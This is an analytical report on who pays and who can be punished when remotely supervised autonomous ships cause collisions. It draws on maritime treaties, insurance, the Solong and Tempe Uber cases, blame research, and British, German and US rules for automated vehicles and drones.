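A victim could also sue the software's maker under product liability law, which in many countries does not require proof of negligence. The 1910 Convention does not prevent claims against other parties on other legal grounds. Such claims after collisions seem rare, possibly because they are hard to win.

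The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive will make some claims against manufacturers easier. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control.

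However, the Directive does little for commercial victims. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The shipping company in the worked example could not use the Directive to recover any of the missing 7.658 million SDR. A fisherman could claim for a broken leg but not for damage to a boat he used only for work. The owner of a private yacht could claim for both an injury and damage to the yacht.

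Manufacturers may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member States can restrict it. This defence could matter for navigation software that fails in a situation no tester had imagined. Software marketed before the December date remains under older rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product.

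Commercial victims would have to rely on negligence or other national rules, which may require them to show what went wrong in a development process involving hundreds of people. Product liability is therefore a useful addition for injured people but a poor substitute for a claim against the shipowner. If it became the main route to compensation, the owner who chose and profited from the technology might pay nothing, while the victim had to pursue a distant supplier.

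### The Legal Committee's position

IMO's Legal Committee completed its scoping exercise in 2021 and concluded that the treaties it oversees could accommodate autonomous ships without major changes or a new instrument, although some might need interpretation or amendment. It listed liability among the matters to resolve. One State asked the Committee to consider strict liability for ships with higher degrees of autonomy.

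The exercise covered only IMO's own conventions, so it left out the 1910 Convention and national rules on fault. The finding that no major changes were needed is reasonable for oil pollution, where fault is mostly irrelevant, but it has little bearing on collisions.

The Committee has since waited for the MASS Code. In 2024, it broadly agreed that uniform liability rules are important but preferred to study the subject in depth once the Code was ready, according to Comité Maritime International's *CMI on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships at LEG111* and the International Union of Marine Insurance's *Report from the Legal Committee (LEG 111)*. A year later, the Committee changed its road map to match the Code's new timetable (IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025)), and in April 2026 it declined to set up a working group while the Code was unfinished.

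The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code five weeks later, so that reason no longer applies. Waiting for real accidents still makes some sense, since nobody yet knows whether software faults, lost links or slow operators will cause most collisions. But several questions do not depend on accident data, including whether a ROC company can use the cap and whether "fault of the vessel" includes a software defect. A working group could draft an agreed interpretation of both while States collect experience with the Code. Courts would not have to follow it, but it would give them a common starting point.

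### What insurance covers

Shipowners usually buy hull insurance for damage to their own ships and protection and indemnity (P&I) cover for claims by other people. Under common English terms, the hull insurer pays three quarters of the owner's liability for damage to another ship, and the P&I insurer pays the rest. In the worked example, the hull insurer would pay about 4.76 million SDR and the P&I insurer about 1.59 million SDR. Insurers can rely on the same cap as the shipowner, which makes their maximum loss fairly predictable.

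Unlike shipowners, software makers have no right to limit their liability for maritime claims, so their insurers cannot rely on a cap. The Comité Maritime International warns that moving liability from shipowners to technology companies would raise significant questions for the current insurance system. If software makers had to insure against unlimited claims, they would probably charge shipowners more for the software.

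An owner also needs to check whether an ordinary policy covers remote operation. Insurers commonly require a ship to comply with its flag State's rules and its classification society's standards, so an owner who let a ROC supervise more ships than its approval allowed could have trouble getting a claim paid. Hill Dickinson add that insurers may require proof of satisfactory cyber defences. Many marine policies exclude losses from malicious cyberattacks, so an owner whose poor security let an intruder take control of a ship might be liable for the damage and uninsured.

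The ROC company needs to be insured, either as a named party on the shipowner's policy or under a separate one. A flag State could ask for proof of insurance before approving the ROC, but a certificate alone may not be enough. LISCR reports that in April 2026 the Legal Committee heard of a case in which a ship sank and claimants could not enforce its insurance. The Committee was concerned that some registries lacked the capacity to assess insurers properly.

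Even sound insurance helps a victim only if the insurer has to pay. Many shipowning companies own a single ship, so there may be nothing left to seize if it sinks. In *The Collision Convention 1910*, Rares proposes letting third parties sue the insurers of a wrecked, badly damaged or abandoned ship directly, up to the amount of the owner's cap. This would be especially useful when the owner, the ROC company and the software maker are in three different countries, because the victim could bring a single claim against the insurer. The victim would still not recover the 7.658 million SDR above the cap.

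## Deciding when a supervisor can be punished

Insurance can pay for a sunken fishing boat, but a master sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally. After a serious accident, a State may withdraw the master's certificate, impose a fine or prosecute. A remote supervisor could face all three over an accident hundreds of miles away, even if the ship's software made the first mistake.

### From a lost certificate to prison

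STCW requires States to investigate reported incompetence or misconduct by holders of their certificates, and to be able to suspend or cancel those certificates. The main purpose is to protect other people at sea, so an authority may suspend an officer who needs retraining but has committed no crime, even though losing a livelihood is a punishment for the officer.

Under section 58 of Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995, a master or seaman of a British ship who endangers the ship or other people through a deliberate act or neglect of duty can face a fine or up to two years in prison. If somebody dies, prosecutors can charge gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

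Section 58 apparently does not cover a person who controls a ship remotely but is not its master. The Act's definition of a seaman requires a person to be employed or engaged "on board" a ship. Its definition of a master does not, so a master ashore could commit the offence. The law of manslaughter applies to both masters and remote operators. A legislature that wants the lesser offence in section 58 to cover operators should name them, because courts are reluctant to interpret criminal statutes broadly.

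### Which State may prosecute

The *Lotus* judgment allowed Turkey to try a French officer for a collision on the high seas. States later reversed that result by treaty, and the rule is now in article 97 of UNCLOS. After a collision or other "incident of navigation" on the high seas, the master or any other person "in the service of the ship" can face criminal or disciplinary proceedings only in the flag State or their State of nationality. Only the State that issued a certificate may withdraw it. Article 58 extends these rules to the exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from the coast, but they do not apply in the territorial sea.

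Article 97 names the master, which includes a master ashore if the law accepts that person as a master. It covers other remote operators only if they are "in the service of the ship". That phrase does not mention the crew or being on board, and someone who steers a ship serves it at least as directly as its cook does. However, the rule protects seafarers from arrest in the foreign ports their work takes them to, and an operator who goes home every evening has little need for that protection. The State where the operator works also normally has jurisdiction over what people do on its territory.

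Suppose an Indian operator in a Portuguese remote operations centre steers a Liberian ship into a Danish fishing boat on the high seas and kills a fisherman.

| State | Connection | If the operator is "in the service of the ship" | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | Flag of the MASS | May prosecute | May prosecute if its law covers conduct in Portugal |
| India | Operator's nationality | May prosecute | May prosecute if its law covers citizens abroad |
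| Portugal | Location of the ROC | May not prosecute | May prosecute |
| Denmark | Flag of the fishing boat | May not prosecute | May prosecute if its law covers deaths on Danish boats |

The wording favours including the operator, since article 97 depends on where the ship is and not on where the person sits. Liberia can then bring charges and Portugal cannot, but the suspect, the witnesses and the control room are all in Portugal, so Liberia has to ask for Portugal's help to reach them. Any agreement between the flag State and the host State should therefore cover extradition too.

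### The master of the Solong

On 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong was sailing from Grangemouth to Rotterdam with its master, Vladimir Motin, alone on watch. At 09:47 British time, it was travelling at about 16 knots when it hit the Stena Immaculate, an anchored tanker carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The explosion killed Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old seaman at the Solong's bow.

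A London jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026. Three days later the trial judge, Baker, sentenced him to six years in prison, of which he must serve four before he is eligible for release (*R v Vladimir Motin*, 2026).

Motin said in his defence that he had seen the tanker and tried to change course, but had failed to take the ship off autopilot. His lawyer accepted that he was at fault but argued that he was not grossly negligent (Insurance Journal, 2026). In a separate ruling on the facts, Baker rejected Motin's account as highly implausible. Motin claimed to have mistaken a robot-head sticker on the autopilot button for a smiley face, although he had sailed with the stickers for months without difficulty. After the crew abandoned ship, he told none of them about a steering problem. He could also simply have ordered a crash stop, an emergency stop using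 the engine, even at half a mile.

The judge concluded that Motin had probably kept no proper lookout for about 47 minutes, and had not noticed the tanker until impact or just before. The tanker had been on the Solong's radar for more than half an hour of that time. This finding helped Motin because his own story, if true, would have meant that he knowingly sailed into a tanker without warning anyone, which the judge considered worse. Sounding the general alarm would "surely" have saved Pernia.

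The Solong had a bridge navigational watch alarm, which sounds if the officer on watch shows no sign of activity. Motin routinely sailed with it off, knowing that this broke SOLAS. The judge treated the lack of an alarm as evidence of complacency and greatly reduced the credit he gave Motin for an otherwise good record, although he made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision. Without any mitigation, the sentence would have been seven years. A court would probably take a similar view of a remote supervisor who habitually mutes alerts, even if nobody can prove that the muted alert would have changed the outcome.

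The Maritime Executive's *UK reports says neither ship had lookouts despite patchy visibility* quotes accident investigators who found that visibility in the area varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout. But being alone did not excuse Motin, because he had working radar, steering and engines and ample time to use them. The case therefore sets no standard for a supervisor who gets 40 seconds' warning. It shows that a court can punish someone who was unaware of a danger if their job was to stay aware of it.

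The case also shows that a few miles can decide whether article 97 applies. The Solong flew the Portuguese flag and Motin is Russian, so Britain was neither the flag State nor his own State. According to IIMS's *MAIB publishes interim report on North Sea collision*, the ships collided 14 nautical miles from Spurn Head. They may still have been in British territorial waters, because the 12-mile limit is measured from the nearest point of the coastal baseline, which may be closer to the collision site than the headland is. Britain could prosecute if the collision happened inside the limit, but article 97 would have reserved the case for Portugal and Russia if it happened outside. Neither the sentencing remarks nor the ruling on the facts discusses jurisdiction.

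### The safety driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez's case is closer than Motin's to that of a remote operator, because she was supervising software while he was navigating his own ship. On 18 March 2018 she was behind the wheel of an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before impact. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact,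 but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly to give the operator a chance to take over. By the end of that second a crash was unavoidable, and the software was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of a collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system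 less carefully because it usually works.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that she pleaded not guilty. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers maintained that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber had made an accident inevitable by taking the second employee out of the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber.

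Because the case ended in a plea, no court ruled on what a person supervising automation owes the public. The NTSB's finding does not answer that question either, because its investigations do not assign fault or legal liability.

Uber's later changes suggest that most of the possible safety gains depended on the company. It put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and rewrote its own software. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit Herzberg. Vasquez could not have made any of these changes. It is hard to call her blameless, because she could have watched the road, but prosecuting only her left out Uber, which had made most of the relevant decisions.

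### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this pattern to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology instead. The operator has limited control over the system but is the nearest person when it fails.

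Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank and were misled. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

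On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Under its certification rules, the autopilot worked correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so by those rules it had not malfunctioned and only the pilots could have failed.

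Ship regulators could repeat this mistake. If a flag State wrote a 60-second warning time into a ship's approval without testing it on people, the Code's promise of "ample time" would become evidence against the supervisor, and every accident after such a warning would look like human error.

Elish contrasts the cases in which operators became crumple zones with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Technicians could not see the fault, and months of inquiry had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. The contrast suggests that the risk to a supervisor is greatest in the days after a dramatic accident, before anyone has examined the software.

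Elish writes about how the public and the press assign blame, and says that specific theories of legal liability are beyond the article's scope. Operators in a crumple zone may also have made real mistakes. Elish acknowledges that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. The concept is a reason to investigate the whole system before blaming the operator, but it cannot show that an operator did nothing wrong. It fits Motin poorly because he had full control of his ship.

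### How people divide blame

Experiments provide some support for Elish's concern. Awad et al. (2020) asked people in the United States to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to monitor the first and correct mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the monitor failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on a 100-point scale.

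An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants.

| Main driver | Monitor | Rating of main driver | Rating of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

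The third row is the closest to remote supervision. Although the machine made the initial mistake, participants blamed the person who failed to correct it 16 points more than the machine. They also blamed the machine about 11 points less than when another machine was monitoring it. In a second study, having a human monitor reduced the machine's blame score to 59.5, from 75.6 when it drove alone.

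The effect disappeared when only one driver was at fault, and participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. In later studies, people received about 11 points more blame than machines in a sample of 375, but less than three points more in a sample of 2,000. The bias seems real, but a regulator should not assume it is always large.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested whether people blame a driver less when automation has made the driver less able to avoid a crash. Participants recognised this reduced ability but still blamed the driver most. This suggests that explaining the science of takeover times to a jury may not be enough for the defence.

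These experiments used short stories about cars, whereas a jury hears evidence for days or weeks, and a judge can direct its attention to what the operator could have done. People may also expect more of a professional master than of a motorist, which could make the bias stronger at sea. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with ships.

### Does the threat of punishment make ships safer?

There are good reasons to keep supervisors liable to punishment. Someone who could lose a career or go to prison has a reason to put the phone away and to report sick when too tired to work. Liability also helps a master resist an employer. A master told to take on a fifth ship can answer that a court would hold the master responsible for the result, and a manager will find that harder to dismiss than a complaint about workload. If nobody in the control room could be punished, managers might more easily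 treat the master as just another member of staff.

The evidence that threats keep people attentive is weak. Uber could dismiss operators for using a phone while operating a test car. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still found 18 who had done so, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors rarely checked the cameras, so this mainly shows that a threat has little effect when people do not expect to be caught. Motin switched off his watch alarm although he had spent 40 years in a profession where negligence can lead to prison.

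The threat of punishment can influence a decision, such as whether to start a video or mute an alarm, but it has much less influence on whether attention drifts in the fourth hour of an uneventful watch. The NTSB found consistent research evidence that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and become more complacent as the system becomes more reliable. Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* reports that British accident investigators reached a similar view of ships' officers, writing in 2025 that "humans do not make good monitors".

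Fear of blame can deter the intervention that the law is meant to encourage. In the first study by Awad and colleagues, a human monitor who wrongly overrode a machine and killed a pedestrian scored 87, compared with 73 for one who failed to correct the machine's mistake. The two stories differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But a supervisor who expected such judgments might hesitate to override software that was only probably wrong.

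The argument about standing is better, but it depends on supervisors having real authority. They gain something from being legally responsible if they can refuse to take on a fifth ship without losing their jobs; otherwise, they only take on risk. Lawmakers who rely on this argument should therefore protect supervisors who refuse extra ships as firmly as they punish those who neglect their duties.

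### What fair treatment guidelines add

Seafarers have long complained that foreign authorities detain them after accidents before investigating what happened. In March 2025, IMO's Legal Committee adopted guidelines, drawn up jointly with the International Labour Organization (ILO), on seafarers detained abroad on suspicion of crimes. According to IMO, they cover due process and protection from arbitrary detention, coercion and intimidation. Seafarers should keep their wages, medical care and right to return home while proceedings continue. The guidelines are also meant to improve coordination between the States involved, shipowners and seafarers.

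The guidelines are voluntary, and States have been slow to apply them. LISCR reports that delegations at the Committee's April 2026 meeting wanted States to train police, prosecutors and maritime authorities to use the guidelines before anyone wrote more rules. IMO's Secretary-General said that serious cases continued, including long imprisonment without a fair trial.

These principles do not prevent a State from punishing a negligent master, so they are compatible with the case for personal exposure. They do rule out detaining whoever was on watch, whether or not they were careful. Such detention gives nobody a reason to be more careful, because punishment can deter neglect only if innocent people can expect to go free.

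The guidelines do less to address Elish's concern, because they cover how authorities treat a suspect, while a moral crumple zone results from how authorities decide who the suspects are. An operator could have a lawyer, an interpreter and a fair hearing and still be the only person on trial because nobody had investigated the company that set the staffing level.

They also fit remote operators imperfectly. An operator arrested in their home city does not need help getting home, and may not count as a seafarer detained abroad. The operator does need the ship's logs, which may be held by an employer with reason to blame the operator. A version for remote operations centres should give accused supervisors a copy of the logs, the alert history and the staffing roster before they have to answer questions.

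### When punishment is defensible

Criminal punishment of a supervisor is defensible when four conditions are met, and the prosecution should have to prove each of them.

- **Knowledge.** The supervisor knew of the danger, or would have known by doing the job properly with the information on the screens.
- **Time.** The supervisor had long enough to understand the situation and act, judged by how trained people perform in tests and not by hindsight.
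- **Power.** The controls worked, and the supervisor had the authority to use them.
- **Breach.** The supervisor seriously departed from a duty that somebody had made clear beforehand.

| Case | Knowledge | Time | Power | Breach | Defensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master of the Solong | Tanker on radar | More than half an hour | Full control | No proper lookout | Prosecution |
| Safety driver in Tempe | Pedestrian in plain view | Two to four seconds | Steering and brakes | Eyes off the road | Prosecution, but of the company too if the law allows |
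| Supervisor whose screens wrongly show an empty sea | None | None | Working controls | None | No punishment; investigate the software |
| Supervisor with simultaneous emergencies on two ships | Both alerts | Enough for one ship | Control of one ship at a time | None | No punishment; investigate the staffing |

The Tempe case is the most borderline of the four. Two to four seconds is very little time to react, and it counts as enough only because Vasquez's job was to watch the road. Uber's training told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. If the company had told Vasquez to wait for an alarm, the same few seconds would not have justified a prosecution.

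Supervisors should not be able to use a lack of knowledge or time as a defence if they caused it themselves. For example, an operator who mutes the alerts and then misses one could have known about it. This rule should not apply if the company turned the alerts down to reduce false alarms, or if the operator was tired because of a roster they could not refuse.

Disciplinary measures need a lower threshold than prosecution. An authority can reasonably suspend a certificate while it retrains someone who coped badly with an emergency, even if that person did nothing culpable. It should not use suspension as a substitute for a criminal charge it could not prove. A legislature could also grant supervisors immunity while software is steering, as some laws do for users of self-driving cars, but that would be hard to justify for professionals whose employers pay them to watch.

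The hardest case is a master who accepts a workload they know is unsafe. Continuing to supervise four ships after a series of near misses could itself be a breach, particularly if the master had the authority to stop one of the ships. But if the master warned the company in writing and the directors kept the same roster, the warning should count in the master's favour, and prosecutors should start with the directors.

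## How road and air law divide the same responsibility

IMO kept a human master for uncrewed ships partly because UNCLOS requires one. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but its member States amended it. Since July 2022, a vehicle has met the requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national rules. Governments can therefore reconsider whether to keep one responsible person, although this is easier for cars than for ships. The amendment has effect only in the country whose rules the car follows, and cargo ships routinely travel between countries.

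Britain and Germany have passed laws for vehicles that drive themselves, and the United States has proposed rules for drones that fly out of their operators' sight. All three sets of rules place the main duties on a company or a vehicle's keeper and give the person supervising a smaller role than a ship's master has.

### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone inside an authorised car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because its self-driving feature is engaged. That person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as running a red light.

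The immunity also continues briefly after the car hands back control. Suppose the car drifts into the wrong lane and then hands over, and two seconds later the person hits an oncoming van. The person has committed no offence if the car's mistake caused the collision and they did what a careful and competent driver could have done in those two seconds.

For other purposes, the user-in-charge counts as the driver. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge can still be prosecuted. Nor does it cover failing to pay a toll or leaving the car in an illegal place. Anyone who tampers with the car to engage the feature where it is not authorised loses the immunity.

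A car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. Ministers must set requirements designed to give the person enough time to prepare and take over, and to keep the car driving safely in the meantime. The car must also deal safely with a person who does not respond. The immunity normally ends with the transition period. But if the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of response, for example by driving on into a roadworks barrier, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity for the result. The MASS Code also calls for "ample time" to take over, but sets no legal consequence for giving a supervisor too little.

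Defendants must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. A motorist may therefore need the car's data as much as a master ashore needs the ship's logs.

The immunity applies only if the car can travel "autonomously", and do so safely and legally. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The safety driver in Tempe would have had no immunity, because her job was to watch the road and brake. Many ships would also fail this test, since the MASS Code expects their operators to be "always able and prepared to take over".

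### The companies that answer for British cars

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", often its manufacturer. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a commentary by the law firm SHMA, describes this entity as responsible for how the car drives. The entity must be of good repute and financial standing, and has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. A public register gives the entity's name.

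However, the driver's criminal liability does not pass to the company. If a car runs a red light even once, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists compliance notices, redress notices and fines among the other sanctions, and notes possible criminal liability if false safety information leads to death or serious injury. A motorist who kills a pedestrian through careless driving can go to prison, but a company whose software makes the same mistake will usually deal with a regulator. This makes sense if the main aim is to correct the software in every car, but a bereaved family may find it inadequate.

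Regulations may also require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the accuracy of the safety information it gives the government. The nominee has no command over any journey.

A car that makes journeys with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way, such as a puncture or a blocked road. It resembles the company that runs a ROC, except that there is no master. The operator's control-room staff have no special status under the Act and lack the user-in-charge's immunity, which covers only people inside the vehicle. An employee who carelessly directed a stranded car into a cyclist could face charges under ordinary criminal law.

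Compensation is handled separately. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to identify the faulty component or the careless employee, and the insurer can then claim from whoever was at fault.

The Act also partly addresses the problem of control rooms abroad. The government can order either kind of company to produce a worker for questioning, by video link if necessary. The company must take every reasonable step to get the worker to attend, even if the worker has no connection with the United Kingdom beyond paid work for the company. A flag State could put the same duty on a ship's Company to question a master in a foreign ROC, without asking the host State to compel the master to attend.

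Almost none of this has been tried, and on the government's timetable no motorist can rely on the immunity yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but the immunity did not take effect then, and ministers cannot authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

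### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 28 July 2021, German law has allowed a vehicle to operate without a driver in a defined area if a natural person (a human being, not a company) acts as its "technical supervisor", according to the law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. The Road Traffic Act, published on the government site Gesetze im Internet, defines the supervisor as the person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it.

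Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and a driverless bus can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The bus stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the bus steers itself. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the bus must refuse and stay in a safe state. The MASS Code gives the human more authority, because its override should let the operator take control at once.

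Section 1f of the Act requires the supervisor to assess manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, deactivate the driving function when the vehicle signals the need, act on the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and contact the passengers when the vehicle puts itself in a safe state. The vehicle prompts the supervisor in each case, and the supervisor does not have to watch continuously.

A driver's duties are heavier. Someone who activates a highly automated function in an ordinary car remains the driver even while the car steers. They may look away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to or when obvious circumstances require it.

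German law can require less of the supervisor because a road vehicle can usually stop. In 2021 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, defined the "minimal-risk state" as a halt at the safest possible place. Either the vehicle or the supervisor can initiate this halt, and the vehicle must also do so if it loses its radio link. Stopping can be dangerous for a ship, so the German model would suit a ship only where it could safely wait for the supervisor to respond.

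Much of the remaining responsibility falls on the vehicle's keeper, who may be a person or a company. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and ensure that somebody supervises it. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that someone who wanted such a vehicle for personal use could hardly meet these duties. The law's drafters evidently had bus companies and delivery firms in mind.

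The keeper is also strictly liable for damage. For autonomous driving, the Act caps this liability at €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property, twice the ordinary limits. Victims can claim more if they prove fault under general law, so the cap is easier to exceed than a shipowner's. In a 2026 briefing, the Bundestag's research service treats the technical supervisor as a new party who can be liable. The supervisor is liable only if at fault, and the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too.

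Germany has since added rules for remote driving, in which a person at a control station steers the vehicle using cameras and a data link. An ordinance has allowed this on public roads since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial. This person is legally a driver, although they may sit in the same kind of room as a technical supervisor.

Someone who approved a bus's own manoeuvre and then took over the steering would move from one set of duties to the other within seconds. A company that offered both services would need to record each change precisely. The MASS Code avoids this problem by keeping the master responsible in every mode of operation.

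### From drone pilot to drone company

Under the current US rules for small drones, known as part 107, each flight has a remote pilot in command. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a new part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the drone is too far away for its operator to see. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes the proposal as moving responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the company.

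The company would fill two main posts. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including training and compliance with the rules. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

An identifiable person would still have a good deal of responsibility. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's guide, quotes the FAA's description of the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. US aviation rules use almost the same words for a pilot in command, so the FAA has given the pilot's traditional authority to a manager. The manager can change staffing and training, which a ship's master ashore often cannot. But a manager with 80 drones in the air may know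 nothing about a particular flight until it has gone wrong.

The FAA would require a coordinator to have five hours' experience with the make and model of drone, and another five every 12 months to stay current. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA as reasoning that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous. By comparison, Britain's trial scheme for remote ship operators averages 80 hours a year.

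DroneUp, a drone operator, opposes removing the remote pilot and argues that the term "flight coordinator" lacks the rigour of established safety posts. It has a point about discipline, because the FAA can ground a careless pilot by suspending the pilot's certificate, but a coordinator would have no certificate to lose. The agency could instead suspend the employer's authorisation, which would put pressure on the people who set the workload but might do little to stop a careless coordinator from moving to another company.

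Nilsson explains that the proposal would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more drones than that person could safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Manufacturers would publish a ratio of drones to coordinators in their manuals, and the FAA would assess, case by case, plans to fly several drones. Manufacturers know their displays and software well, but they also benefit from a high ratio, which helps sell drones. The FAA could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring tests in which several drones fail at once.

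A permit for package delivery would cover up to 100 active drones and one for aerial surveying up to 25, regardless of how many coordinators the company employed. Operators that wanted larger fleets or planned riskier flights would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA supervision and a formal safety management system.

The proposal has stricter fatigue rules than shipping law. Staff could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten continuous hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. STCW's rest rules would allow 91 hours of work a week.

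The FAA's proposal would make pilots of crewed aircraft partly responsible for avoiding collisions. In some circumstances, they would have to give way to the drones if their aircraft did not broadcast its position. The FAA reopened this part of the proposal for public comment in January 2026. The MASS Code does not give autonomous ships a similar right of way.

None of these rules is final. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that a White House office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July. Congress set a deadline of 7 December, but the FAA had published the proposal 11 months late.

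### Where the ship's master differs

| | Ship under the MASS Code | British self-driving car | German driverless vehicle | US drone under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | One human master at a time | The self-driving entity, and a licensed operator if nobody is in charge | The keeper and a human technical supervisor | The company, its operations supervisor and its flight coordinators |
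| Who pays | Usually the shipowner, up to a cap based on tonnage | The insurer, which can claim from whoever was at fault | The keeper, without proof of fault up to a cap | No special rule; state law generally makes a negligent company pay |
| Who can be punished | The master, and operators under some laws; the Company can lose its certificates | The companies, mainly through a regulator; staff under ordinary criminal law | The supervisor and keeper, for breaching their own duties | The company, through penalties or loss of authorisation; staff under ordinary criminal law |
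| Machines per person | No fixed maximum | No maximum in the Act | No maximum in the Act | As many as the coordinator can safely manage |

No regime in the table sets a number of machines per person, but the US proposal comes closest to a usable rule. If a coordinator supervising 20 drones missed an engine failure, the FAA could ask whether the company should have assigned that many. The MASS Code does not limit how many ships a master can supervise.

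Applying the British and German compensation rules at sea would help victims more than any change to the master's role. A pedestrian hit by a driverless German bus can claim from its keeper without showing that the supervisor made a mistake. Governments could give people injured at sea the same right and still keep the master's role.

Unlike the people in the other three regimes, the master has a recognised right to refuse. A German supervisor can deactivate a vehicle, but has no general authority over the keeper's commercial decisions. A flight coordinator would depend on the operations supervisor, who works for the same company and may be under pressure to keep the drones flying. Shipping regulators who copied the company-based model would need to preserve the master's authority to stop an unsafe voyage, or give it to someone else.

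### Accidents and enforcement

Britain's immunity and the US drone proposal have no accident record because neither has taken effect. Germany's rules are five years old, but many of its automated buses and vans have run as trials with a safety driver on board. Such trials provide little evidence of how a technical supervisor copes alone.

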